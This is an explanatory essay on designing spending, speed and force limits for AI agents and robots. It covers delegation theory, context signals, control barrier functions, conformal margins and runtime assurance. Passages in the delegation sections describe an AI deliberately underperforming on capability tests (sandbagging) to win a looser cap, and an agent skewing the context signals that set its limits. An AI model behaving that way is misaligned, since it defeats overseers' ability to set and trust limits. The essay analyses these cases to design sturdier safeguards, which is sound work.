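Holmström proved that no other set of permitted actions does better than the cap in this example, including sets that also forbid some amounts below it. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, explain the effect of removing a narrow band of choices. Suppose the agent may not spend between $4,000 and $4,200. If it wanted to spend $4,050, it now spends $4,000, which is better for the principal, but if it wanted to spend $4,150, it spends $4,200, which is worse. When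 all prices are equally likely, these changes cancel on average but make spending more variable, so the principal loses.

The result holds well beyond the uniform example. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that permitting a single interval of actions is optimal when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Amador and Bagwell study a case where the agent always prefers a higher action than the principal does and the conflict depends only on the action. A cap is then the best rule for a broad range of preferences if high states are at least as likely as low ones. The principal in their model can also permit exceptional actions that require wasteful paperwork, and they give conditions where a plain cap is still best.

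They apply the theory to trade agreements, in which governments promise not to raise a tariff above a ceiling. Many governments charge less than their ceiling. In the model, this is because they raise tariffs to the ceiling only under strong political pressure. Similarly, the fact that an agent rarely reaches its cap does not prove that the cap is too high, since the cap may exist for the few cases in which the agent would otherwise go much further.

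### What a context reading adds to a cap

Suppose the principal can use a context model to find out whether the right price is below or above $5,000. The best cap is then $4,000 in the lower half and $9,000 in the upper half. The expected loss falls 15%, from 0.00867 to 0.00733, and the typical error falls from $931 to $856. The best fixed cap is already $9,000, so all of the improvement comes from tightening the cap in the lower half.

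If the context model divides the range into n equal parts, each at least twice as wide as the bias b, the loss is b² − 4nb³/3. If the parts are narrower than that, the best cap for each part is its midpoint, and the cap always binds.

| What the context model can distinguish | Expected loss at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00867 |
| Halves | 0.00733 |
| Fifths | 0.00333 |
| Tenths | 0.00083 |

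Once the context model distinguishes fifths or finer divisions, it makes every decision and the agent's knowledge adds nothing. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) notes that, in the extreme case, a principal who could choose a signal that reveals the state would never delegate. A context model therefore complements an agent best when it is cheaper but much coarser than the agent's knowledge.

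The figures also assume that the model always classifies purchases correctly. If it mistakes an expensive purchase for a cheap one, the agent can spend only $4,000 on something that should cost up to $10,000. With caps of $4,000 and $9,000, an error rate of about 2% in both directions cancels the gain from knowing which half the purchase is in.

Unlike in the invoice example, needless restrictions cause nearly all the harm here. The squared loss penalizes underspending by $1,000 as much as overspending by $1,000, and the bias is small. A false permission lets the agent overspend by at most $1,000. The model therefore suits an agent that pads its budget, but not one that might empty the account.

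### Who controls the context signal

Suppose the agent itself reports whether the purchase is cheap or expensive. Its objective favors spending more, so it always reports "expensive" and gets the $9,000 cap, and the loss returns to 0.00867. Adding more cap levels does not help, because the agent still picks the highest one, so a context-dependent limit based on the agent's own report works the same as a fixed limit.

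The agent can have this kind of control without explicitly reporting anything. It may write the summary that the context model reads, choose which documents to attach, or describe a purchase as urgent. An outsider who profits from the payment can influence the context model through the invoice. By contrast, a warehouse robot has little influence over a laser scanner on the wall.

Bergemann and colleagues show that an agent's partial control over the information used to set its limit can be harmless, depending on which way the agent can shift that information. In their example, an AI developer tests a model's capability and uses the score to set its cap. A capable model can deliberately score badly, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak model cannot score well. The best cap depends on how the model's bias varies with its capability.

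Suppose capability k is at most 1 and bias is 0.4k − 0.1, so more capable models are more biased. If the developer knew each model's capability, it would give a model with k = 1 a cap of 0.7 and one with k = 0.8 a cap of 0.78. But the stronger model can underperform on a capability test to get the higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, a cap based on the test score is no better than one common cap. When bias falls with capability, the stronger model gets the higher cap and has no reason to hide its ability, so the developer does as well as if it knew every model's capability.

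The same test applies to other context signals. A signal can safely loosen a limit if the agent cannot produce the reading that loosens it. It matters less if the agent can make a situation look more dangerous than it is, because that only tightens the limit.

Some signals come from a source that is probably, but not certainly, honest. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an adviser who reports truthfully with a known probability and can otherwise send any message. The rule with the best worst-case outcome takes advice at face value only if the decision-maker's resulting beliefs stay within a certain region. Advice that would move them outside the region moves them only to its boundary. Applied to a context model, the rule acts like an outer cap on how far a reassuring report can raise the limit.

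### Where the assumptions fail

Whether a plain cap is the best limit depends on how often different situations arise. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with only two equally likely situations. The agent's favourite action is 0.5 in one and 1 in the other, and the principal's is 0.1 lower in both. If the principal permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent picks the principal's favourite each time and the loss is zero. The best cap is 0.9, which still lets the agent choose 0.5 in the first situation and leaves a loss of 0.005. Permitting only two actions still beats a cap if the situations are concentrated near those two points rather than exactly at them.

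Valid payment amounts often have gaps between them. A refund should match the original purchase, and an invoice should match the order, so amounts in between are nearly always wrong. Sapien's refund rule excludes them by permitting only amounts that appear in recent transactions. A cap set at the largest of those amounts would also allow any smaller refund.

The requirement is milder when the right amounts vary smoothly. For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao's condition is that the probability density must not fall at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. At a bias of 0.1, the density can fall by a factor of up to about 2.7 over each tenth of the range. A cap can therefore still be best for a company that makes many more small purchases than large ones. A smaller bias makes the condition easier to meet.

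Jia considers a principal who knows only the average state, not the distribution, and wants the best guarantee over all distributions with that average. If the average exceeds the bias, drawing the cap at random and telling the agent the result gives a better guarantee than any fixed cap. Each fixed cap has its own worst-case distribution, and randomising protects against these because nobody can tailor the distribution to a cap that the principal has not yet drawn. If the principal knows the distribution, randomising is no better than the best single cap. The result covers one decision. An agent that could resubmit a payment until it drew a high cap would defeat the scheme, so a company would have to keep each draw in force for a while.

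Simple limits work better when it is uncertain what the agent wants. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) look for the set of permitted actions with the best worst-case outcome across broad classes of possible preferences. If the action is a single number, such as an amount of money, that set is always an interval without gaps. In slides on the same work (2025), they explain that sophisticated rules leave more room for manipulation. Jia's gaps work because the agent's preferences are known exactly. If the agent instead wanted 0.7 when the right amount was 0.4, it would choose 0.9.

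An agent may also prefer the same action in every situation. One that wants to spend as much as possible will always spend up to the cap, so the principal gains nothing from what it knows. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) makes this point about every interval rule and studies a different arrangement, in which the principal either accepts the agent's proposal or rejects it and takes an outside option. This is close to sending large payments to a person for approval. Because a cap makes no use of such an agent's knowledge, a context reading is most useful when the agent is least trustworthy, provided the agent cannot influence the reading.

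Finally, Ball and Gao drop the assumption that the agent already knows the right action. If finding out takes effort, a tight limit can remove the agent's reason to investigate. When the bias is small, the best rule sets a cap and also forbids actions close to the one the agent would choose without investigating. The agent must then go higher or lower, which gives it a reason to learn which is right. For AI agents, this matters only if the agent has a reason to avoid investigating, for example because it counts against a computing budget.

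### Deciding where to trust the agent

A designer can also vary how much it relies on the agent rather than how large an action it permits. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study an AI that decides who receives a treatment and may be aligned with the designer or working against it. The designer knows how often treatment helps in each group of people, sets the share of each group to treat, and restricts how much information the AI receives. The AI then chooses the individuals.

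The same model can describe refunds, with a payoff of 1 for granting a valid request and −1 for granting an invalid one. In a group where half of the requests are valid, the company earns an average of 0 per request by granting all or none. If it lets a fully informed AI choose which half to grant, it earns 0.5 with an aligned AI and loses 0.5 with a hostile one. In a group where 90% are valid, the company earns 0.8 by granting everything. If the AI chooses which 90% to grant, the company earns 0.9 with an aligned AI and 0.7 with a hostile one. The AI can therefore help or hurt the company more when the company is less sure whether a given request is valid.

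With full information, the possible gain equals the possible loss in both groups. Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer can improve the ratio of gain to loss by restricting the AI's information, and that the restriction should be one-sided. In a group where treatment usually fails, the AI may receive conclusive evidence that treatment will help someone, but the designer may limit evidence that treatment will do harm. The restriction is reversed in a group where treatment usually works. A designer who worries more about the worst case should rely on the AI only in groups where treatment is about as likely to work as to fail, and make a single decision for everyone in each of the other groups.

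This is a context-dependent limit that an AI cannot manipulate through its reports, because the designer observes the groups directly and knows their success rates. Like cumulative limits, the treatment rates bound the total damage without anyone checking each decision, but they do not stop a hostile AI from choosing the wrong people to treat.

### Rules, standards and the case for simplicity

Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule because the legislature sets it before anyone drives, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to interpret and apply each time. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper for conduct that occurs often.

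Because agents act often, a rule can quickly save more money than it cost to write. If engineers spend $20,000 writing and testing a rule, and judging each case costs 50 cents more than applying the rule, the rule is cheaper after 40,000 actions. An agent that handles 500 payments a day reaches that number in 80 days. People can also inspect a rule before the agent acts, whereas they can only sample the judgements that a language model will make under an instruction such as "allow reasonable payments".

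This argument does not show that a limit should be one fixed number. Kaplow distinguishes when a law receives its content from how complex it is, and does so again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). A formula that sets a robot's speed based on its distance from a person is a detailed rule, since its designers settle everything except the measurement in advance. A language model that decides during each task whether a payment seems reasonable works more like a standard. Both produce context-dependent limits, but the advantages of rules apply only to the formula.

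Simple rules also forbid harmless actions, whose benefits are lost, and permit some harmful ones, which an agent that looks for loopholes can exploit. More detailed rules can correct both faults. Complicated rules are hard for people to learn and follow, but software can evaluate a hundred conditions as easily as one. This weakens the traditional case for simplicity, which regulators have also debated for bank capital rules.

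The remaining argument for a fixed limit is that mistakes in a context-dependent one take more effort to find. Each added condition needs data, testing and protection from manipulation, and it may be wrong in the same situations as the agent. A condition based on the company's own order records may be worth that effort when one based on an interpretation of the supplier's letter is not, even if both seem equally accurate in ordinary use.

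## Theory: how errors in reading the context change the limit, and what contains them

When a context model misreads the situation, the software enforces the wrong limit. The harm depends on the size of the error and on what else restrains the agent. No single safeguard contains every error. For example, a safety margin protects against small measurement errors but does little when a sensor fails to detect a person.

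### A speed limit from stopping distance

The earlier formula for a safe robot speed allowed for a walking person and for sensing error. Without these, and with braking rate a, reaction time t and distance d to the person, it simplifies to:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

If the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts in 0.3 s, it may drive at up to 2.29 m/s when the person is 2 m away and up to 0.94 m/s when the person is 0.5 m away. A fixed limit set for 0.5 m is therefore 59% lower than the speed that would be safe at 2 m.

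Suppose the sensor reads 1 m when the person is actually 0.5 m away. The limit rises to 1.49 m/s, and at that speed the robot needs 1 m to stop. It covers 45 cm before the brakes act, which leaves only 5 cm for braking, and it reaches the person at 1.41 m/s. If the sensor instead reads 0.5 m when the person is 1 m away, the error only wastes time, because the robot drives 37% slower than it safely could.

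If the robot drives at its limit and the brakes act before contact, the contact speed depends only on the braking rate a and the sensor's error. If the sensor overstates the distance by e metres, the robot would stop e metres beyond the person, so it reaches the person at √(2ae). Even a 2 cm error gives 0.28 m/s. Because the speed rises with the square root of the error, halving the error reduces the speed by only 29%.

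Knowing the exact distance to a person is not enough to set a safe speed if the person moves. When someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot's safe speed is 1.10 m/s at a distance of 2 m and only 0.02 m/s at 0.5 m. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi, 2022) sets the person's speed to zero when planning a robot's path, because a planner can hardly predict it. The limit applied during the movement must still allow for someone who starts walking.

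### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions extend this calculation to other machines. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe safety with a function b(x) of the machine's state x, such as its position and speed. The state is safe when b(x) is zero or more. For the robot, b can be the distance that would remain after a stop:

b = d − vt − v²/2a

The software allows an action only if b does not fall too fast:

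db/dt ≥ −α(b)

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when b is zero. The simplest choice is λb, which means that b may shrink at a rate of at most λ times its current value. It can approach zero but never cross it. If the person stands still, this limits the robot's acceleration u to:

u ≤ (λb − v)/(t + v/a)

With λ = 2 per second, a robot moving at 1 m/s may accelerate at up to 2.4 m/s² when the person is 2 m away. It has to brake at 0.1 m/s² when the person is 1 m away, and at 1.1 m/s² when the person is 0.6 m away.

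If the agent proposes an action that breaks the constraint, the software substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. For a large class of machines the constraint is linear in the action, so a computer can find this substitute quickly. Ames and colleagues report a theorem showing that a system starting in a safe state stays safe under any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the constraint. If noise pushes the system out of the safe states, the constraint drives it back.

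The same idea works for money. Suppose each payment can use at most 10% of the balance above a reserve. With $10,000 above the reserve, the first payment can be up to $1,000, and if the agent spends all of that, the next can be up to $900. The account never falls to the reserve, however many payments the agent makes, provided that the software uses the true balance.

The theorem also assumes an accurate model of the machine. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) applied such a filter to a learned walking program for a humanoid robot whose real mass differed from the official model by more than 8 kg. They show that when the model error is bounded, the robot stays near the safe states but not strictly inside them. Their best filter cut violations of the robot's limits from 10.04 to 0.80 per second on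 the real machine, and to zero in simulation, where the model was nearly exact.

### Margins for measurement error

A filter that works from an estimated state can keep the estimate inside the safe area while the machine leaves it. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, demonstrated this on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, that had to stay within 2 m of its starting point. In simulation, they made the position reading 0.4 m too low and drove the vehicle forward at 1 m/s. With the ordinary filter, it left the safe area after 3 seconds. The real vehicle, which used a camera to estimate its position, left after 6.7 seconds, while the estimate remained inside.

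Their remedy needs a bound ε on the measurement error. The filter then applies a stricter constraint:

db/dt − ε(k₁ + k₂|u|) ≥ −α(b)

It computes b and its rate of change from the estimate. The constants k₁ and k₂ describe how strongly a position error can affect the calculation. Larger actions u need a larger margin. With ε set to 0.4 m, both the real and the estimated position stayed in the safe area. In the stopping-distance example, the equivalent is to subtract ε from the measured distance before calculating the speed.

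The margin takes up space even when the reading is right. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates that one collaborative robot arm needs a separation of 0.236 m before any allowance for sensor error. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) adds the position errors of the person and the robot separately to this distance. An error bound of 0.4 m, like that of the Segway's camera, would raise the required separation for this arm to about 0.64 m.

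The guarantee fails if the error exceeds the bound. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) assumes a bound that holds at all times, which is hard to ensure for a camera in changing light. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that some robust filters use fixed settings, so violations remain possible when the error grows. Filters that account for every state consistent with the reading avoid this but are more conservative and harder to scale.

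### Conformal prediction and its limits

Conformal prediction sets the margin from data. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) combines it with a control barrier function. For a distance sensor, the procedure is:

1. Collect n readings that played no part in developing the sensor's software, and measure the true distance for each.
2. Calculate by how much each reading overstates the distance.
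3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. To cover a share 1 − δ of future readings, use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 readings and δ = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The probability that the next reading overstates the distance by more than this margin is then at most 5%. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the new reading is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning it could equally well have appeared anywhere among them.

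A 5% miss rate is high for a machine that takes 10 readings a second, since it allows an average of one miss every two seconds. For a rate of 0.1%, the designer needs at least 999 readings. With exactly 999, the margin is the largest error in those readings. The guarantee also holds only on average across all conditions, so the misses may be concentrated in the most dangerous ones.

Suppose the error exceeds the margin in 1% of readings in clean air and 41% in dusty air. If 10% of the calibration readings come from dusty air, the overall miss rate is 5%, as intended. If the air is later dusty half the time, the miss rate rises to 21%, although neither the sensor nor the software has changed.

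*When Environments Shift* (2026) studies this problem for robots among other moving agents, whose behaviour may differ from the training data. Changing the limit can itself cause a shift. For example, a robot that drives faster takes blurrier pictures, and people may move differently around it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that versions of conformal prediction that adapt as conditions change generally lose the probabilistic guarantee for control. It instead bounds the worst shift that an update to the controller could cause and enlarges the margin accordingly, so the guarantee depends on that bound.

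A system can allow for error in a measured distance by adding 20 cm, but some judgements about context have no obvious safety margin. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of switching off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. They also ask what it means for a situation to be outside the training data when a model has learned from the whole internet. The other safeguards matter more when a system must judge whether maintenance is under way or whether an invoice is genuine.

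### Outer caps

An outer cap limits the harm from a false permission but does not make one less likely. The table compares the cap with margins for the robot described above. Speeds are in metres per second, and the person stands still. In the last two columns, the person is 0.5 m away and the robot is moving at its limit when it begins to stop.

| Design | Limit at 2 m, read correctly | Contact speed if the sensor reads 1 m | Contact speed if the sensor reads 4 m |
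|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2.29 | 1.41 | 3.44 |
| Margin of 0.2 m | 2.15 | 1.10 | 3.34 |
| Margin of 0.5 m | 1.92 | 0 | 3.19 |
| Cap of 1.2 m/s | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Margin of 0.5 m and cap of 1.2 m/s | 1.20 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Fixed limit of 0.94 m/s | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.5 m margin prevents contact when the error is no larger than the margin, and it reduces the speed at 2 m by only 16%. It hardly helps if the sensor misses the person and measures the distance to a wall 4 m away. The cap helps in that case but reduces the speed at 2 m by 48%.

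A designer can set the cap according to how much harm is tolerable if the reading fails completely. For robots that may touch people, Faroni and colleagues explain that the speed limit depends on the robot's mass and shape and on tabulated limits for contact force. A cap at that speed keeps even an undetected person safe, but the distance reading may then add little.

When the context model would allow a payment above the cap, raising the cap brings a gain G if the model is right and a harm H if it is wrong. Raising the cap is worthwhile as long as the share of false permissions among these cases is below G/(G + H). With a gain of $2 and a harm of $10,000, as in the invoice example, that threshold is about one in 5,000. If fraudsters favour large payments, the share of false permissions rises with the amount until raising the cap further is no longer worthwhile.

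A cap on each action does not limit the total harm from an error that persists. If a context model wrongly classifies a supplier as trustworthy, the error may affect every invoice from that supplier, so the design also needs a cumulative limit that does not depend on the context model's output.

### Fallback limits

A fallback limit protects against errors that the software can recognise, such as a missing signal or two sensors that disagree, but not against a wrong reading that looks normal. The safest fallback is usually the worst-case limit, which for many agents means stopping.

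But stopping is not always safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, explain that cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm halt but makes a walking humanoid fall. Their robot therefore has to stay powered to keep its balance. If it is on one foot when the stop signal arrives, it has to finish the step, and braking too hard can also make it fall.

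Tests interrupted the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. A watchdog timer, which triggers a stop when valid messages stop arriving, brought the robot to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. But this fallback depends on the balancing software, which has no safety certification. The robot's calculated worst-case time from detecting a person to standing still is about 1.1 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time, more than the shorter side of the robot's 3 m by 1.5 m workspace.

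Fallbacks also reduce how much work an agent gets done. After any stop, an operator has to clear the cause and confirm a restart before the humanoid can move again. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that robots can keep working with a person about 0.2 m away if sensors measure the person's position continuously. A robot that falls back to a light curtain stops as soon as someone crosses the beam, even if that person is far from its arm.

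### Independent sensors

A second sensor protects against errors that only the first one makes. The software uses the shorter of the two distances, so it wrongly permits an action only if both sensors overstate the distance. If each sensor does so in 1% of readings and the errors are independent, both do so at the same time in 0.01% of readings.

Errors often share a cause, such as dust or a software fault. Ding and colleagues cite a conservative engineering assumption that 10% of dangerous failures affect both channels. The rate at which both sensors fail together is then about 0.11%, so the second sensor reduces false permissions by a factor of 9 instead of 100. The second sensor also adds needless restrictions. If each sensor understates the distance in 2% of readings, at least one does so in almost 4%.

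A third sensor with a majority vote reduces both types of independent error but does not remove shared causes of error. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Synergistic Simplex* that copies of a learned component remain vulnerable to the same design faults. They recommend using different algorithms or types of sensor.

### Expiry of old readings

A reading that was right when the sensor took it may be out of date by the time the robot uses it. In *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021), the separation distance between robot and person includes both the sensor's position error and its delay. The formula for a walking person adds the age of the reading to the reaction time, because the robot and the person keep moving during both.

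If the sensor reads 2 m and the person may walk at 1.6 m/s, the robot's speed limit is 1.10 m/s when the reading is fresh and 0.42 m/s when the reading is half a second old. The limit reaches zero after 0.95 seconds, when the reading has expired. The limit therefore falls gradually to the fallback value, but a slow network slows the robot even if nobody has moved.

If price changes are independent from one moment to the next, the typical change in a price grows with the square root of the time elapsed, so a price that is four times as old needs twice the margin.

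### Fast tightening and slow loosening

Software can lower a limit immediately but raise it only gradually, so that a brief error can't loosen it much. Suppose a sensor misses a person 0.5 m away for a tenth of a second and reads 4 m instead. If the limit can rise instantly, it jumps from 0.94 to 3.44 m/s. If it can rise by only 0.5 m/s each second, it reaches 0.99 m/s before the sensor detects the person again. An error that lasts 5 seconds still raises the limit to 3.44 m/s.

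The robot loses time whenever the person really leaves. If the limit rises from 0.94 to 2.29 m/s in this way, the loss is about 0.6 seconds compared with accelerating at 2 m/s². The EU's fraud-rate exemption, by contrast, loosens faster than it tightens.

Gradual changes can also make control smoother. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that corrections from new measurements can make a filter switch rapidly back and forth near the edge of the safe area. It addresses this by using an allowance larger than the known correction.

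### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a complex agent act until its next action could make recovery impossible, and then hands control to a simple controller. The classic version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it as the basis for supervising machines with learned components. A typical control cycle has four steps:

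1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that would result.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the agent's action takes effect. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

For the mobile robot, the backup controller applies the brakes, and the check passes if the robot can stop before it reaches the person. The speed limit based on stopping distance is therefore a simple case of this design.

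The main controller can also be a human. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. Its automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

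Runtime assurance limits the effects of the agent's errors, whatever their cause. Engineers can replace the agent without verifying the backup controller again. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can also replace advance verification of the backup controller, so the backup can be a neural network.

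A backup controller does not protect against errors in the monitor's own reading. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design is safe only if the monitor and the backup controller work correctly in every cycle. If the monitor measures a person's distance as 1 m when it is 0.5 m, it brakes too late, and the robot hits the person at 1.41 m/s.

Bansal and colleagues address this by giving a car's safety layer its own obstacle detector, which uses laser measurements and a conventional algorithm instead of machine learning. They can state that detection is certain when an obstacle at distance x has a height of at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Because the detector may miss low obstacles until they are close, the car has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

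In an earlier version of the design, the safety layer could only bring the car to a full stop. The newer version first sends the violated constraint back to the driving software, which proposes another action. It stops the car only if the second proposal also fails. The guarantee stays the same because the same check applies to both proposals. It still holds only if the check is sound, conditions are within the detector's specification, and at least one safe action exists.

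### When no safe action remains

A limit on actions cannot help if every available action leads to harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no braking command can prevent the crash. This can also happen when a reading is accurate but late. If a person steps out 0.5 m in front of a robot driving at 2.29 m/s, the speed limit falls to 0.94 m/s, but the robot cannot slow to that speed in time.

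Designers therefore define the safe states more narrowly, as those from which a backup controller can still keep the system safe. For the Segway, Cosner and colleagues simulate the backup controller one second ahead and check that the vehicle would stay within its boundary and reach a state in which it can balance. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* extends the method to limited motors and uncertain measurements, and proves that at least one safe controller exists. The drawback is that the agent has to avoid states that are harmless in themselves but from which the backup controller could not recover.

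These guarantees depend on their assumptions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats a context-dependent driving system as safe only if the context is accurate, the constraints are valid and a safe action is available. In simulated walks over uneven ground, Muraccioli and colleagues found that constraints sometimes conflicted, so that no action satisfied all of them. The infeasibility rate was about 5% for one version of their filter and 11% for the other. As fallbacks, they tried damping the joints and returning to the learned program with limits on motor force. Neither significantly changed how long the robot kept walking, typically 10 to 11 seconds.

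Asking a person for help is slower, and Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests can overwhelm operators. Asking is a reasonable fallback when the action can wait, as with an invoice that can be paid tomorrow, but not when a robot is about to fall.

A trading agent can also run out of safe actions. If it holds a large position and buyers disappear, a limit of zero on new trades does not stop the losses. The limit has to apply while the agent builds the position, and even in a good market it has to be based on how much the agent could sell in a bad one.

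## Experiments with robots and simulated vehicles

Few experiments compare a fixed limit with a context-dependent one on the same task. In those that do, varying the limit improved safety or speed, depending on how strict the fixed limit was. Most of these experiments used readings that are easy to get right, such as a force measurement or the simulator's own data. Models that must recognise danger in a camera image make many more mistakes.

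### A simulated highway merge

Tomashevskiy compared both kinds of limit in a simulator where a car learns to merge onto a highway. Traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise changed during the test. One version of the car had no limits, and another had the same limits in all conditions. A third used LILAC+, a safety layer that adjusts the limits to current and predicted conditions in three ways:

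- It sets the required gaps, the time to collision and the closing speed according to the traffic.
- It tightens these thresholds if it predicts that conditions will change faster than the car can adapt.
- It spreads a budget for the total safety cost over the remaining time steps.

An action has to satisfy all three rules. The budget rule turns a cumulative limit into a limit on each action:

highest cost per step = (B/N) / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1))

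Here B is the remaining budget, N the number of steps left and R the predicted risk. The ratio ρ compares how fast the car would have to adapt with how fast it can, and α and β are weights. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, the car may incur a cost of 0.1 per step when the predicted risk is zero, and 0.05 when αR is 1.

The table gives averages over 30 runs from 10 random seeds, under the strongest changes in traffic. Clearance measures the buffer around the car.

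| Limits | Time steps with a violation | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| Context-dependent | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

Context-dependent limits reduced violations by 67% compared with fixed limits, but reduced the reward by 8%. Varying a limit is usually meant to allow work that a fixed limit set for the worst case would prevent. In this experiment, however, the fixed limits were too loose for the worst traffic, since violations still occurred, and LILAC+ improved safety by applying stricter limits when they were needed.

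Whether the drop in violations justifies the lost reward depends on how harmful a violation is. Introducing fixed limits reduced reward by 0.36 units for each violation avoided, while switching from fixed to context-dependent limits reduced it by 3.0 units per violation avoided. The experiment did not include a stricter fixed limit, which might also have brought violations down to 1.55. But the car kept about 5% less clearance with context-dependent limits than with fixed ones, so the improvement did not come simply from keeping more distance everywhere.

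The experiment barely tests the effect of errors in measuring the current context, because LILAC+ gets the traffic density, aggressiveness and noise level directly from the simulator. These values are almost always right, though LILAC+ can still forecast the context incorrectly. A real car would have to infer other drivers' aggressiveness from their movements.

### Force limits that tighten on contact

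Varying a limit saved time in an experiment with a real robot arm. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, taught the arm to insert an industrial connector with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. The arm can use up to 30 N while it moves freely, but once its sensor measures a contact force, the limit shrinks towards 5 N:

limit = 30 N × (m + (1 − m)e^(−F/θ))

F is the measured force, m sets the lowest possible limit, and θ determines how quickly the limit falls. The 30 N bound is an outer cap that still holds if the sensor misses a contact.

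A limit that reacts to the force it permits can start to oscillate. Suppose the arm always pushes as hard as the limit allows, and θ is chosen so that the limit should settle at 5 N. If m is zero, the first contact at 30 N cuts the limit to almost zero, the force disappears, and the limit jumps back to 30 N. If m is 0.15, which keeps the limit above 4.5 N, the successive limits are 30, 4.5, 5.2, 4.9 and 5.0 N. The limit settles only if a small change in force near the target causes a smaller change in the limit.

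To test this on the real arm, the researchers commanded it 20 times to press against a rigid stop with a force of 20 N. The measured force took an average of 0.3 seconds to settle within 1 N of the target. The limit therefore provides little protection in the first moment of impact, when a fragile part could already break.

Stranghöner and colleagues compared the adaptive limit with a constant one while a person steered the arm to record demonstrations. Every attempt succeeded with the adaptive limit, in 4.5 seconds on average, while 90% succeeded with the constant limit, in 5.2 seconds. The failed attempts ran out of time, so the constant limit slowed the task rather than making it less safe. Each method in the study started from 20 demonstrations, so the difference in success may come from only two attempts. The trained program later inserted the connector in 3.5 seconds, but the researchers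 do not report how it would have performed with the constant limit.

### Whether an agent uses the limit it knows

An agent that knows its limit can plan for it, for instance by approaching a fragile part more slowly. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) tested this with a simulated arm that pushes a peg into a tilted hole.

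Each task came with a force limit between 6.5 and 9 N and a permitted range for the controller's gain, which determines how strongly the arm corrects deviations from its path. Software enforced the gain range, but nothing enforced the force limit. The program received the force limit as an input and lost reward during training when the force approached or exceeded it, so the limit worked like an instruction. An attempt counted as a success only if the peg went in fully and the force stayed within the limit throughout.

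The program succeeded in 85.8% of attempts. The same program trained without the force limit as an input succeeded in 82.4%. With five training runs, this difference could be due to chance. A simple controller with its gain fixed at the middle of the permitted range succeeded in 50.1%.

These averages do not show how much the programs differed at the strictest limit, 6.5 N, where the one that was given the limit succeeded in 36.9% of attempts and the other in 3.1%. Both could insert the peg, but the program without the limit nearly always exceeded it. The program with the limit advanced more slowly when the limit was lower, while the other's behaviour barely changed.

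Another version received the gain range but not the force limit. It had the highest average success rate, 89.3%, because it acted cautiously under every limit. A high success rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent responds to its limit. When limits vary little, constant caution can work just as well.

By contrast, the trading agents described earlier chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated how close they were to forced closure. One likely reason for the difference is that training rewarded the robot for using the number.

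Giving a program a force limit still does not replace enforcing it. When He and Deng lowered the limit to 5.5 N, lower than any used in training, the program slowed down further and usually got the peg in, but it exceeded the limit and no attempt counted as a success. The success rate also fell to 14.9% when friction was higher than in training, and to zero for every method when friction, stiffness, position and sensor noise all changed together.

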